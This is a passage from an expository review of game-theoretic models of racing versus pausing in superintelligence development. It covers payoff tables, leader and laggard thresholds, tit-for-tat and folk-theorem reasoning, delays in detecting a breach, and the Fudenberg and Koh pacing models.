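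Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman expect this trade-off to be mild for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need unusually large data centres and no civilian industry would yet depend on the result. They concede that the trade-off would become worse if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to manage with much less hardware.

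### How racing affects safety and the rival

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also begins by granting most of what advocates of racing assume. Its first objection is that making AI systems do what their developers intend would remove only one of several dangers. An obedient system could still help a small group seize power. A rival might still start a war to prevent its own defeat. Competition could also lead people to hand more and more decisions to machines until nobody was in charge. Guarding against these dangers takes laws, negotiations and institutions, which take time to develop, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up.

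Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's second objection is that racing leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. The objection is a reply to advocates of racing, who often say that researchers need powerful systems to study, so slowing down would slow safety work too. Much safety research also consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when a system fails one.

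They show the effect of these arguments by changing one number in a table:

| Payoff to a state | As advocates of racing see it | As revised |
|---|---|---|
| It alone races (T) | 4 | 4 |
| Neither races (C) | 3 | 3 |
| Both race (R) | 2 | 1 |
| The other alone races (S) | 0 | 0 |

Both columns are prisoner's dilemmas, because each state would still do better to race if the other paused. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the ranking of the numbers matters, and the revision doesn't change that ranking. To turn the race into a trust game, they would have to lower the lone racer's payoff below 3. Their list of dangers gives some reason to do so, since a lone racer could also lose control of its system or provoke a war.

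The case for pausing is stronger if winning the race would bring less of an advantage. An advanced system might let a state dominate rivals whose AI is far behind, but not those only slightly behind. The leader would then need a long lead, which is hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only the top level would stop a determined attack by a powerful state, so a rival could steal a finished system. It could also train its own system on the leader's outputs or sabotage the leader's data centres. These possibilities lower T, the payoff from racing while others pause. They also raise S, the payoff from pausing while others race, because a state that had fallen behind could catch up.

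Even so, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that racing may be warranted against a rival that is certain to race. They deny that any rival is certain to race, and add that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to do so. This second point holds only in a game where each state sees and responds to the other's actions, because neither can influence the other if both choose once and at the same time.

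### The chance of disaster at which the game changes

How dangerous would superintelligence have to be for a race to become a trust game? The online post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* answers with a simple model. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes and each side gets 0. A side that builds it safely gains some amount, taken here as 1, and its rival loses the same amount. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. Whoever finishes first has a chance d of losing control, which costs both sides k times as much as winning is worth. The four payoffs are

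T = (1 − d) − dk

C = 0

R = −dk

S = −(1 − d) − dk

A state prefers a joint pause to racing alone when T is below 0, which happens when

d > 1/(1 + k)

If disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good (k = 1), the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when the chance of disaster reaches 50 per cent. If disaster is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent.

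The post uses this result to dispute Hunter Ash's claim that deterrence would fail unless the chance of disaster was "well north of 50%". That figure fits the model only if disaster is about as bad as winning is good. Ash also pointed out that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and using it are the same act. The post accepts this distinction but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Building nuclear weapons resembles a prisoner's dilemma because an unmatched arsenal is worth having. Launching them resembles a trust game, since a first strike brings retaliation that leaves the attacker worse off than peace. If building superintelligence is like launching nuclear weapons, the trust game is the better comparison.

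A joint pause would still take trust, however. Suppose that disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good. The formula for the trust game then gives these figures, calculated here from the post's assumptions:

| Chance of losing control | T | C | R | S | Game | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
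| 15% | −0.5 | 0 | −1.35 | −2.2 | Trust game | 63% |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Trust game | 44% |
| 40% | −3 | 0 | −3.6 | −4.2 | Trust game | 17% |

Just above the 10 per cent mark, a state would have to be almost certain that its rival was pausing. The post is right that the cost of losing the race never turns a trust game back into a prisoner's dilemma, since it doesn't affect the comparison between racing alone and a joint pause. But a higher cost of losing increases the trust a pause requires. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, the 44 per cent in the table would rise to 62 per cent. Ash's fear of defeat is therefore still a good reason to insist on strong verification.

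The value of k is also open to dispute. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever. That leader would have a lower k and accept a greater risk. The post's response is that government leaders, unlike some heads of AI companies, probably don't think this way. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have also put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. That estimate would be enough for a trust game at k = 9, but only if the governments that would sign an agreement shared it.

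### A model with a leader and a laggard

The post treats the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for one side being ahead and calculates how much a state must fear losing control before it pauses. The paper is a May 2026 preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Dung is one of its seven authors, and two others hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the petition for a ban on superintelligence.

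Each of two states, a leader and a laggard, either pauses or races, and one of them then builds superintelligence. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start in computing power, research and economic strength. At Δ = 0 the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
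- The cost of losing control, C, counts in units of a safe win. At C = 4, a disaster is four times as bad as a safe win is good, and both states suffer it whoever built the system. (C no longer means the payoff from a joint pause.)
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins. Near σ = 0 the smallest lead settles the contest, and as σ grows, luck matters more.
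- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner's system stays under control. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

For state i facing state j, the expected payoff is

(chance that i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (chance that j wins) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C]

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ, which raises its chance of winning from P to

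P/[P + (1 − P)e^(−B)]

The same formula applies to the laggard, with 1 − P in place of P. When the two states are equal and σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Comparing the payoffs from pausing and racing gives four thresholds. A state pauses when C is at least as large as the figure in its cell:

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
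| **Leader** | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1 |
| **Laggard** | [W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1 | [sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P − 1 |

The left-hand column is easier to follow when rearranged. A winner that loses control forfeits its safe win, worth 1, and also suffers C. A state that races therefore has an expected loss of (1 − s) × (1 + C) each time it finishes first, but it gains W when it would have lost had it paused. A clear leader would usually have won anyway, so it gains little by racing and pauses at a lower C than the laggard.

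The four thresholds divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, a joint pause is the only stable outcome.
- In Trust, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races.
- In Preemption, a joint race is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.

### Equal rivals

The paper shows its thresholds as curves on a graph. The figures from here on are calculated from its formulas. With equal capability, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the thresholds for both states are about 1.6 against a pausing rival and 8.9 against a racing one. Below 1.6 only a joint race is stable, between 1.6 and 8.9 both outcomes are, and above 8.9 only a joint pause is. One cost from each range gives these payoffs:

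| Cost of losing control (C) | Racing alone | Joint pause | Joint race | Pausing alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Preemption |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.31 | Trust |
| 10 | −0.53 | 0.50 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Safe Harmony |

The Trust range is wide, and the confidence a state needs in its rival falls sharply across it as C rises. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 per cent confident that its rival will too. That threshold falls to 31 per cent at C = 4 and 3 per cent at C = 8, so a pause can become realistic before a government's C reaches 8.9.

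In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven explains that a moratorium becomes stable when the expected payoff from racing turns negative. Under the formulas, however, a state prefers a joint pause before that point. A lone racer's expected payoff turns negative only when C passes about 5.7, but at 1.6 racing already brings a state less than the 0.50 it can expect from pausing.

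More uncertainty makes a pause easier. At σ = 0.2 the limits fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners improves a state's chance of winning by less. A smaller winner's advantage also helps: with W = 0.7 and σ back at 0.1, the limits are about 0.8 and 5.9. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. But in their formulas one of the two states always builds it, so σ measures how much the result depends on luck. Doubts about whether anyone can build it would need a separate term.

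### When one state is ahead

Now give the leader a head start of Δ = 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time. Depending on C, the outcome is one of three:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Leader | Laggard | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.4 | Races | Races | Preemption |
| About 1.4 to 3.6 | Pauses | Races | Subversion |
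| Above about 3.6 | Pauses | Pauses | Safe Harmony |

In the middle range, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing alone. The leader could push that back to 12 per cent by racing too, but the risk of disaster would then be 15 per cent whoever won. At C = 2.5, the leader's expected payoff is 0.48 from pausing and 0.37 from racing, so it pauses even though the laggard races. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race.

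This example no longer has a Trust world. Once C passes 1.4, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, so the laggard doesn't need reassurance. It keeps racing because it hopes to overtake a careful leader. At σ = 0.1, the formulas rule out Trust once the gap exceeds about 0.13, slightly less than the 0.15 of safety that a racer gives up for speed. An agreement between near-equals therefore depends mostly on verification, while an agreement between a clear leader and a laggard depends on making second place acceptable to the laggard. If the leader could credibly promise to share enough of the benefits to bring W down to 0.7, the laggard would stop racing at a C of about 2.2 instead of 3.6.

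### How far the results depend on the assumptions

Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk. They base the figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which median forecasts of extinction are around 5 per cent and an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 per cent. But those surveys concern advanced AI in general, and they don't isolate the extra danger from racing. The model also makes the safety level do two jobs, since 1 − s is both the risk a racer takes and the speed it gains. Changing the risk therefore moves the limits in opposite directions. With equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

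| Assumption | Only racing is stable below | Only pausing is stable above |
|---|---|---|
| Racing carries a 15% risk and pausing none | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk and pausing none | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk and pausing none | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Racing carries a 15% risk and pausing 5% | 2.7 | 13.8 |

A more dangerous race makes a joint pause stable at a lower C, but it also makes a joint race harder to escape, because a racer that takes more risk gains more speed. If cutting corners were dangerous but not much faster, the case for pausing would be considerably stronger than the paper suggests.

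The last row drops the assumption that a full pause removes all risk, but keeps the speed gained by racing the same. Even a 5 per cent risk after a pause raises both limits by more than half.

The word "pause" also has an unusual meaning here. One state still builds superintelligence in the end, and under a joint pause it does so safely, so each of two equal states keeps an even chance of coming first. But Scher and colleagues' treaty could keep everyone from building it for decades. A small change to the model can represent that kind of halt. Suppose that the halt is worth 0.5 to each state and that a lone racer is certain to win. The racer can expect 0.85 − 0.15C, so a joint halt is stable once C exceeds about 2.3. But a state that halts alone is now certain to lose, and at W = 1 it always does better by racing too. Safe Harmony no longer occurs, and the game remains a trust game however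 high C rises, much as in the August post. Selfish states might therefore keep a long halt willingly, but neither would begin one without good evidence that the other was halting too.

Roussel and colleagues list several other simplifications. In their model, the two states choose only once, but a real race would unfold over years, and pausing might become less attractive as the remaining safety gains shrink. Drawing on Armstrong and colleagues, they expect additional players to leave less room for a moratorium. The model also ends the race when one state succeeds, so it omits the danger that the loser later builds an unsafe system. Including that danger would probably strengthen the case for an agreement that covers everyone. Real governments also answer to voters and parties, who may care more about the next election than about a risk some years away.

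The model's most important assumption is that C is one objective number that both states share. LaCroix and Mohseni's threshold game uses perceived losses instead. If two equal states disagree, with one putting C at 1 and the other at 10, the worried state pauses even while its rival races, and the unconcerned state takes the lead. A government could therefore gain by appearing less worried than it is.

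Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government's C is nearer to 1 or to 4. Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven acknowledges that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing.

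## The case that a pause holds while each side answers the other's moves

A pause can hold even if each state would gain by racing while the other pauses, as long as each expects its rival to notice a breach and respond soon enough to leave the breaching state worse off. This argument works even if pessimists are right that the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is better for a state than a joint pause (T > C). It therefore doesn't depend on Katzke and Futerman's view that racing alone is worse. The rival must also still have something to withhold when it responds.

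### Tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments

Under the grim trigger, a state responds to a single breach by racing forever. Tit-for-tat is milder: a state pauses in the first period and then copies its rival's previous move, so if the rival returns to the pause, the state does the same one period later.

Because tit-for-tat forgives, a rival has two ways to exploit it. It can race for good, which pays no better than it would against the grim trigger. Or it can race every other period, collecting T and then taking its punishment, S, while it pauses. Steady pausing beats this second plan if

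δ ≥ (T − C)/(C − S)

where δ is the discount factor. Take two states with the payoffs from the four-player example: T = 44, C = 32, R = 20 and S = 8. Both plans fail once δ reaches 0.5, so here the milder strategy deters as well as the grim one.

Tit-for-tat owes its fame to the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who ran two computer tournaments around 1980. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, describe the rules and re-analyse the results. In the first tournament, 14 researchers submitted programs that played the prisoner's dilemma 200 times against each of the others, against a copy of themselves and against a program that chose at random. A program earned 5 points for defecting alone, 3 for joint cooperation, 1 for joint defection and nothing for cooperating alone. (With these points, tit-for-tat needs a discount factor of 0.67 to deter a rival and the grim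 trigger needs only 0.5.)

Tit-for-tat was the simplest entry in Axelrod's first tournament, and it won with an average of 504 points a match, where unbroken cooperation would have earned 600. It won again in a second, larger tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants Axelrod had told about the first result. He attributed its success to four traits: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and it is easy for rivals to understand.

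Later work supports some of these traits better than it supports tit-for-tat itself. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to replay it in two stages, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of forming the groups, tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the time and another program won 30 per cent. But together, the eight programs that never defected first won 99.7 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a tournament of 176 strategies, repeated 50,000 times, in which tit-for-tat never came first. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew on 195 strategies and 45,600 tournaments and found no strategy that did well in every setting.

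The scoring rule matters more for a pause than the exact ranking does. Axelrod added up points over all matches, so a program lost nothing if its opponent did slightly better. Tit-for-tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing, and it came last when Rapoport and colleagues counted matches won instead of points. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival is closer to counting wins than points. The tournaments are therefore decent evidence that reciprocity works when players care about their own results, but much weaker evidence that it works between two powers that each care about the gap between them.

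### Mistakes and forgiveness

Inspectors will sometimes report a breach that never happened, perhaps because a permitted data centre looks like a forbidden one. Under the grim trigger, one false alarm ends the pause for good. If false alarms come in 2 per cent of periods, the pause has only a two-in-three chance of lasting 20 periods, even though neither state meant to break it.

Tit-for-tat also works badly when states make mistakes, but for a different reason. If both states follow it and one races by mistake, the other retaliates by racing in the next period. The first then retaliates in turn, and they keep alternating until another mistake occurs, which can either restore the pause or start a joint race. In the long run, the states spend a quarter of their periods in each of the four possible combinations of pausing and racing, however rare the mistakes are. Their average payoff falls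 from 32 to 26, so they lose half of what they gained by both pausing instead of both racing.

Game theorists have proposed two main fixes for tit-for-tat. Generous tit-for-tat lets some breaches go unpunished, and contrite tit-for-tat accepts punishment for its own mistakes without retaliating. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) recounts how Wu and Axelrod, in 1995, tested both against the programs from the second tournament, with 1 per cent of moves flipped at random. Both did well. Glynatsi and colleagues also found that generosity helps when there is noise, though in short matches a readiness to retaliate worked better.

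Generosity has a price, because a deliberate cheater benefits from it too. Let f be the chance that a state overlooks a breach. A rival that races for good then gets T again in a share f of later periods, and the condition for deterring it becomes

δ(1 − f) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

With δ = 0.9 and the payoffs above, a state can overlook up to 44 per cent of its rival's breaches before the rival gains by cheating. If both states overlook 40 per cent, a single mistake leads to an average of only one and a half rounds of retaliation before one of them stops retaliating. The limit is lower for a less patient rival, falling to 17 per cent at δ = 0.6 and zero at δ = 0.5.

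### What the folk theorem does and doesn't settle

The general result behind all these strategies is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. Each player in a repeated game can secure some payoff for itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma this payoff is R, since a state can always race. According to the theorem, if players are patient enough, almost any set of average payoffs that the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, provided it gives every player more than that player can secure alone.

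A joint pause passes this test easily, since each state gets 32 rather than the 20 it would get from a joint race. Many worse arrangements also pass. Suppose that one state always pauses while the other openly races in one period out of four. The first state averages 26 and the second 35. Both do better than in a joint race, so two patient states could settle into this arrangement and enforce it by threatening to race.

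The folk theorem is therefore a good answer to the claim that self-interested states can never sustain a pause, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. Something else has to steer them towards the joint pause, such as a treaty that states plainly what counts as a breach and what will follow. The usual versions of the theorem also assume that players see each other's past moves well enough to respond to them, and this assumption is the hardest to satisfy in a pause.

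### When a breach goes unseen

Suppose that a state breaches the pause and its rival goes on pausing for k periods, including the one in which the breach began. The cheater collects T for k periods instead of one, and only then does the joint race start. Its total is

T(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) + δᵏR/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pause is worth C/(1 − δ). Comparing the two gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R)

At k = 1 this is the ordinary grim-trigger condition. Each additional period that the breach stays hidden shrinks the left-hand side and leaves the right-hand side unchanged. With δ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5, the pause survives a delay of six periods (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48).

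The longest delay at which a pause still holds is shorter when the prize is bigger, or when one side might finish a decisive system before its rival can respond. The last column below adds a 10 per cent chance in each period that the game ends this way, which lowers the effective discount factor to 0.81. As before, C = 32 and R = 20.

| Payoff to the cheater (T) | Threshold | Longest delay, δ = 0.9 | Longest delay if the game may also end |
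|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 3 periods |
| 56 | 0.67 | 3 periods | 1 period |
| 80 | 0.80 | 2 periods | 1 period |
| 140 | 0.90 | 1 period | None |

The delay includes the time inspectors take to find a violation and the time a government then takes to believe the report, decide what to do and restart its own programme. A cheater keeps its advantage throughout.

Inspectors rarely work to a fixed schedule, so it may be more realistic to give them a constant chance p of exposing a breach at the end of each period. The condition is then

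δp/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − C)/(C − R)

For T = 44 and δ = 0.9, an 11 per cent chance of detection per period is enough to sustain the pause. The average wait before detection is then nine periods, which is longer than the fixed delay the same pause could survive. The pause can survive a longer average wait when detection is random because a cheater may be caught at once, and it gives early losses more weight than late ones. However, this works only against a state that wants a steady stream of gains. If a cheater needs six periods to finish a decisive system, it has about an even chance of finishing undetected.

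### A race against a moving safety threshold

These repeated games assume that the technology doesn't change. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh let both capability and safety advance, and ask when two rivals will restrain themselves without being forced to.

Their players are profit-maximising firms. In a footnote they suggest that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't model governments. The model has these parts:

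- Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. Its capability is the sum of its past progress.
- A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. It stands for how much capability alignment research and institutions can handle.
- As long as the more capable firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all profits for both.
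- A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β, where α is larger than β. Development itself costs nothing.
- Firms discount future profits at a rate r. (This r has nothing to do with the multiplier in the public goods game.)

In this model, pacing means that both firms stay level and advance at speed g along the safety threshold. A firm slightly above the threshold pauses until safety catches up, but neither firm ever stops for good, so the model is closer to Amodei's proposal than to MIRI's treaty.

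Start with two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the threshold. If the hazard above it is constant, the value of each course, per unit of current profit, is

joint pacing: 1/[r − g(α − β)]

joint racing: 1/[r − (α − β) + λ]

Slowing from full speed to g reduces each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β) but lets it avoid the hazard λ. Joint pacing is better when λ is at least as large as that reduction.

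A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more. It loses (1 − g)α in growth, because its rival's progress goes on eating into its profits. These two costs are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem, which compares a pattern of racing everywhere with one of pacing where possible:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If λ lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
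- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing everywhere isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a discount rate of 3, the formulas give:

| Hazard above the threshold | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | Racing |
| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing |
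| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

In the middle range, both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard equivalent to 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead and considers slowing to let the other catch up. If it expects the other to pace once they are level, slowing down leads to lasting safety. If it expects the other to race regardless, slowing is worth 0.340 and racing 0.345, so it races. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so the leading firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, much as in the trust game.

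### Safety progress, patience and danger

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in the example, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.4 and 0.8. If g falls to 0.1, they rise to 0.9 and 1.8, and a hazard of 0.6 no longer allows pacing. Pacing therefore depends on safety researchers making visible progress, and a period of restraint in which they learn little is both pointless and hard to sustain.

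A higher hazard helps pacing because it makes the race worse. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate has no effect on the cutoffs. If the hazard grows as capability pulls further ahead of safety, patience also helps pacing, because the worst of the race lies in the future and a patient firm gives the future more weight.

Fudenberg and Koh convert a growing hazard into an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally bad. With r = 3, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold has an effective value of 0.9, in the middle range. If the players are more patient, with r = 2, the same hazard has an effective value of about 1.12. This is above the upper cutoff, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

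Starting a pause early also helps it hold. In this model, any system above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause until safety catches up with it. With a constant hazard of 0.9, level firms will pause and wait only if they are less than about 0.06 units above the threshold. At that limit, the wait is 0.12 time units. Firms further above the threshold race, because they would lose more by waiting in danger than they would gain from the safety that follows. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is about 0.02 units. This result matches the pessimists' claim that a pause is hardest to keep when a decisive system is near, but for a different reason.

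### Why the grim trigger works so well here

Fudenberg and Koh also work out when the threat of an endless race can sustain pacing. They allow more general profits but assume that the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. This threat, called a grim trigger, then supports permanent pacing if and only if each firm prefers joint pacing to joint racing at every point along the way.

This test is much easier to pass than the usual one, which also counts the cheater's immediate gain, T − C. Each firm can immediately see and respond to its rival's speed, so a cheater never races alone. This corresponds to k = 0 in the delay condition, which makes the left-hand side 1 and reduces the condition to C ≥ R.

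The test is also as lenient as possible, because a firm can guarantee itself at least the value of joint racing by racing, whatever its rival does. No strategy could therefore hold it to an agreement worth less than that. The limit on the hazard makes the threat believable, because it ensures that a firm does best to race when its rival races.

Firms don't need a punishment as harsh as the grim trigger. In the pacing pattern behind the main theorem, a firm that falls behind races only until it catches up, and then both firms pace again. With exponential profits, as in the basic model, this forgiving response works from the same lower cutoff as the grim trigger. When both sides can see everything, they have little reason to choose a punishment that one misunderstanding could make permanent.

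But cooperation between firms isn't always cautious. If the hazard is in the middle range and r + λ is less than α, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing above the safety threshold, each holding back while the other advances. Both accept more danger than they would by pacing because they earn more. Reciprocity can therefore sustain an outcome that the firms want but the rest of the world may not.

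### When development is hidden

AI companies use their newest systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag, L, between building a system and deploying it. A rival sees the system only when it is deployed, and it brings neither profit nor danger until then.

A firm that secretly speeds up can race for L units of time while its rival still paces. By the time the rival finds out, the cheater is (1 − g)L ahead, and since neither can go faster than 1, it keeps that lead for as long as both race. With a constant hazard, cheating is worth

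(1 − e^(−aL))/a + e^(−aL)/b

where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first term covers the time before the rival responds, and the second covers the race afterwards. In the middle range of hazards, pacing survives if this is no more than 1/[r − g(α − β)], the value of pacing.

Take α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3 again, with a hazard of 0.9. Then a = 2.4 and b = 2.9, and pacing is worth 0.4. The two values are equal at L = 0.61, so pacing survives a lag of up to about 0.61 time units. A firm that cheated for that long would build a lead of 0.30, which would make its profits 36 per cent higher than in a level race. If the hazard is 0.6, pacing survives a lag of only about 0.09. The full pattern, with a second column for faster safety progress, looks like this:

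| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag, g = 0.5 | Longest lag, g = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | Any |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | Any |

Transparency and safety research can partly substitute for each other. At a hazard of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 triples the longest lag at which pacing holds, which may be easier than cutting the lag to a third. Where the table entry is "Any", pacing holds without a threat of retaliation, because a firm whose rival paces does best to pace too, even if no one would ever catch it cheating. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing to hold.

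If the firms start level, joint racing remains an equilibrium of this hidden game, whatever the lag or the hazard. A firm that slows down alone doesn't reduce the danger, because its rival still sets the frontier. So even very frightened players may need an agreement before they start to slow down.

The unit of time in these figures is arbitrary and only the ratios between the rates matter, so the figures are not forecasts. If one unit is a year, a hazard of 0.9 means a 59 per cent chance of disaster in the first year of a race, the tolerable lag is about seven months, and the firm values a dollar of profit due in a year at 5 cents. If one unit is a decade, the hazard is 9 per cent a year, the tolerable lag is about six years, and the discount rate is 30 per cent a year.

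Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by admitting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Besides catching unsafe systems, the outside evaluators embedded in each company under Amodei's first step would let each company hold back without fearing that the others had secretly sped up.

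### From firms to governments

Governments differ from firms in some ways that make restraint easier. Players in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that players who also cared about harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. Governments presumably do care about such harm, at least when their citizens' lives are at risk.

Other differences make restraint harder. The most important is that nobody in this model ever wins. A lead raises profits gradually, the race continues, and a firm that has fallen behind can still punish the leader by racing. If pessimists are right that a decisive system would end the contest, the model applies only to the years before such a system comes within reach and omits the moment they worry about most. Hidden systems are also harmless and useless in the model until a firm deploys them, whereas a state might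 use a secret system for espionage or to speed up its research on the next one, and so gain from a breach during the lag as well as after it.

### Doubt about whether the rival will respond

Reciprocity also requires a rival willing to reciprocate. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that may each suspect that the other will never stop. Stopping is permanent in this model, so a firm can't punish its rival by starting again. It can only stop and hope that the rival does the same when it finds out. The danger in the model comes from developing new systems, and it disappears once both firms have stopped.

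If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither races past the point where a firm racing alone would choose to stop. The first to stop there can count on the other to follow. This confidence weakens when news arrives late, because the first firm's profits shrink and the danger continues until its rival finds out. If news is slow enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In the main example (r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), this happens once the average delay exceeds 15 time units. The threshold is that high only because the race is so deadly, with a disaster expected after about one time unit.

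When each firm doubts that the other will stop, a much shorter delay in news matters, and faster news doesn't always help. Suppose, in the same example, that each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 time units on average to reach its rival, both can still keep to a plan to stop together on a fixed date, because waiting to see whether the other has stopped would take too long. If the news takes between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and the race goes on until disaster. If it takes less than about 0.56 units, it arrives soon enough that a firm gains by stopping first, even against a rival it barely trusts.

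Better inspections could therefore make a pause harder to begin at first, if they encourage each government to wait for the other to stop first. This problem disappears once each side sees more than about a 12 per cent chance that the other is willing to stop. Above that level, as news of the other side's moves gets faster, there is no longer a range of speeds in which every equilibrium is a race.

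## How quickly a secret breach is found and answered

A threat to answer a breach works only if a state can find the breach and restart its own programme before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. The time it has to do both is the response window. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long this window might be, what using it would cost, and why it shrinks as a pause goes on. Gan has in mind Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

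### How long a rival needs to catch up

In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's work. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs more than six months to catch up.

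Suppose that diffusion closes a share v of the gap each month and that, when the leader stops, it contributes u times as much to the follower's progress as the follower's own research does. If the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, it catches up after

ln(1 + u)/v months

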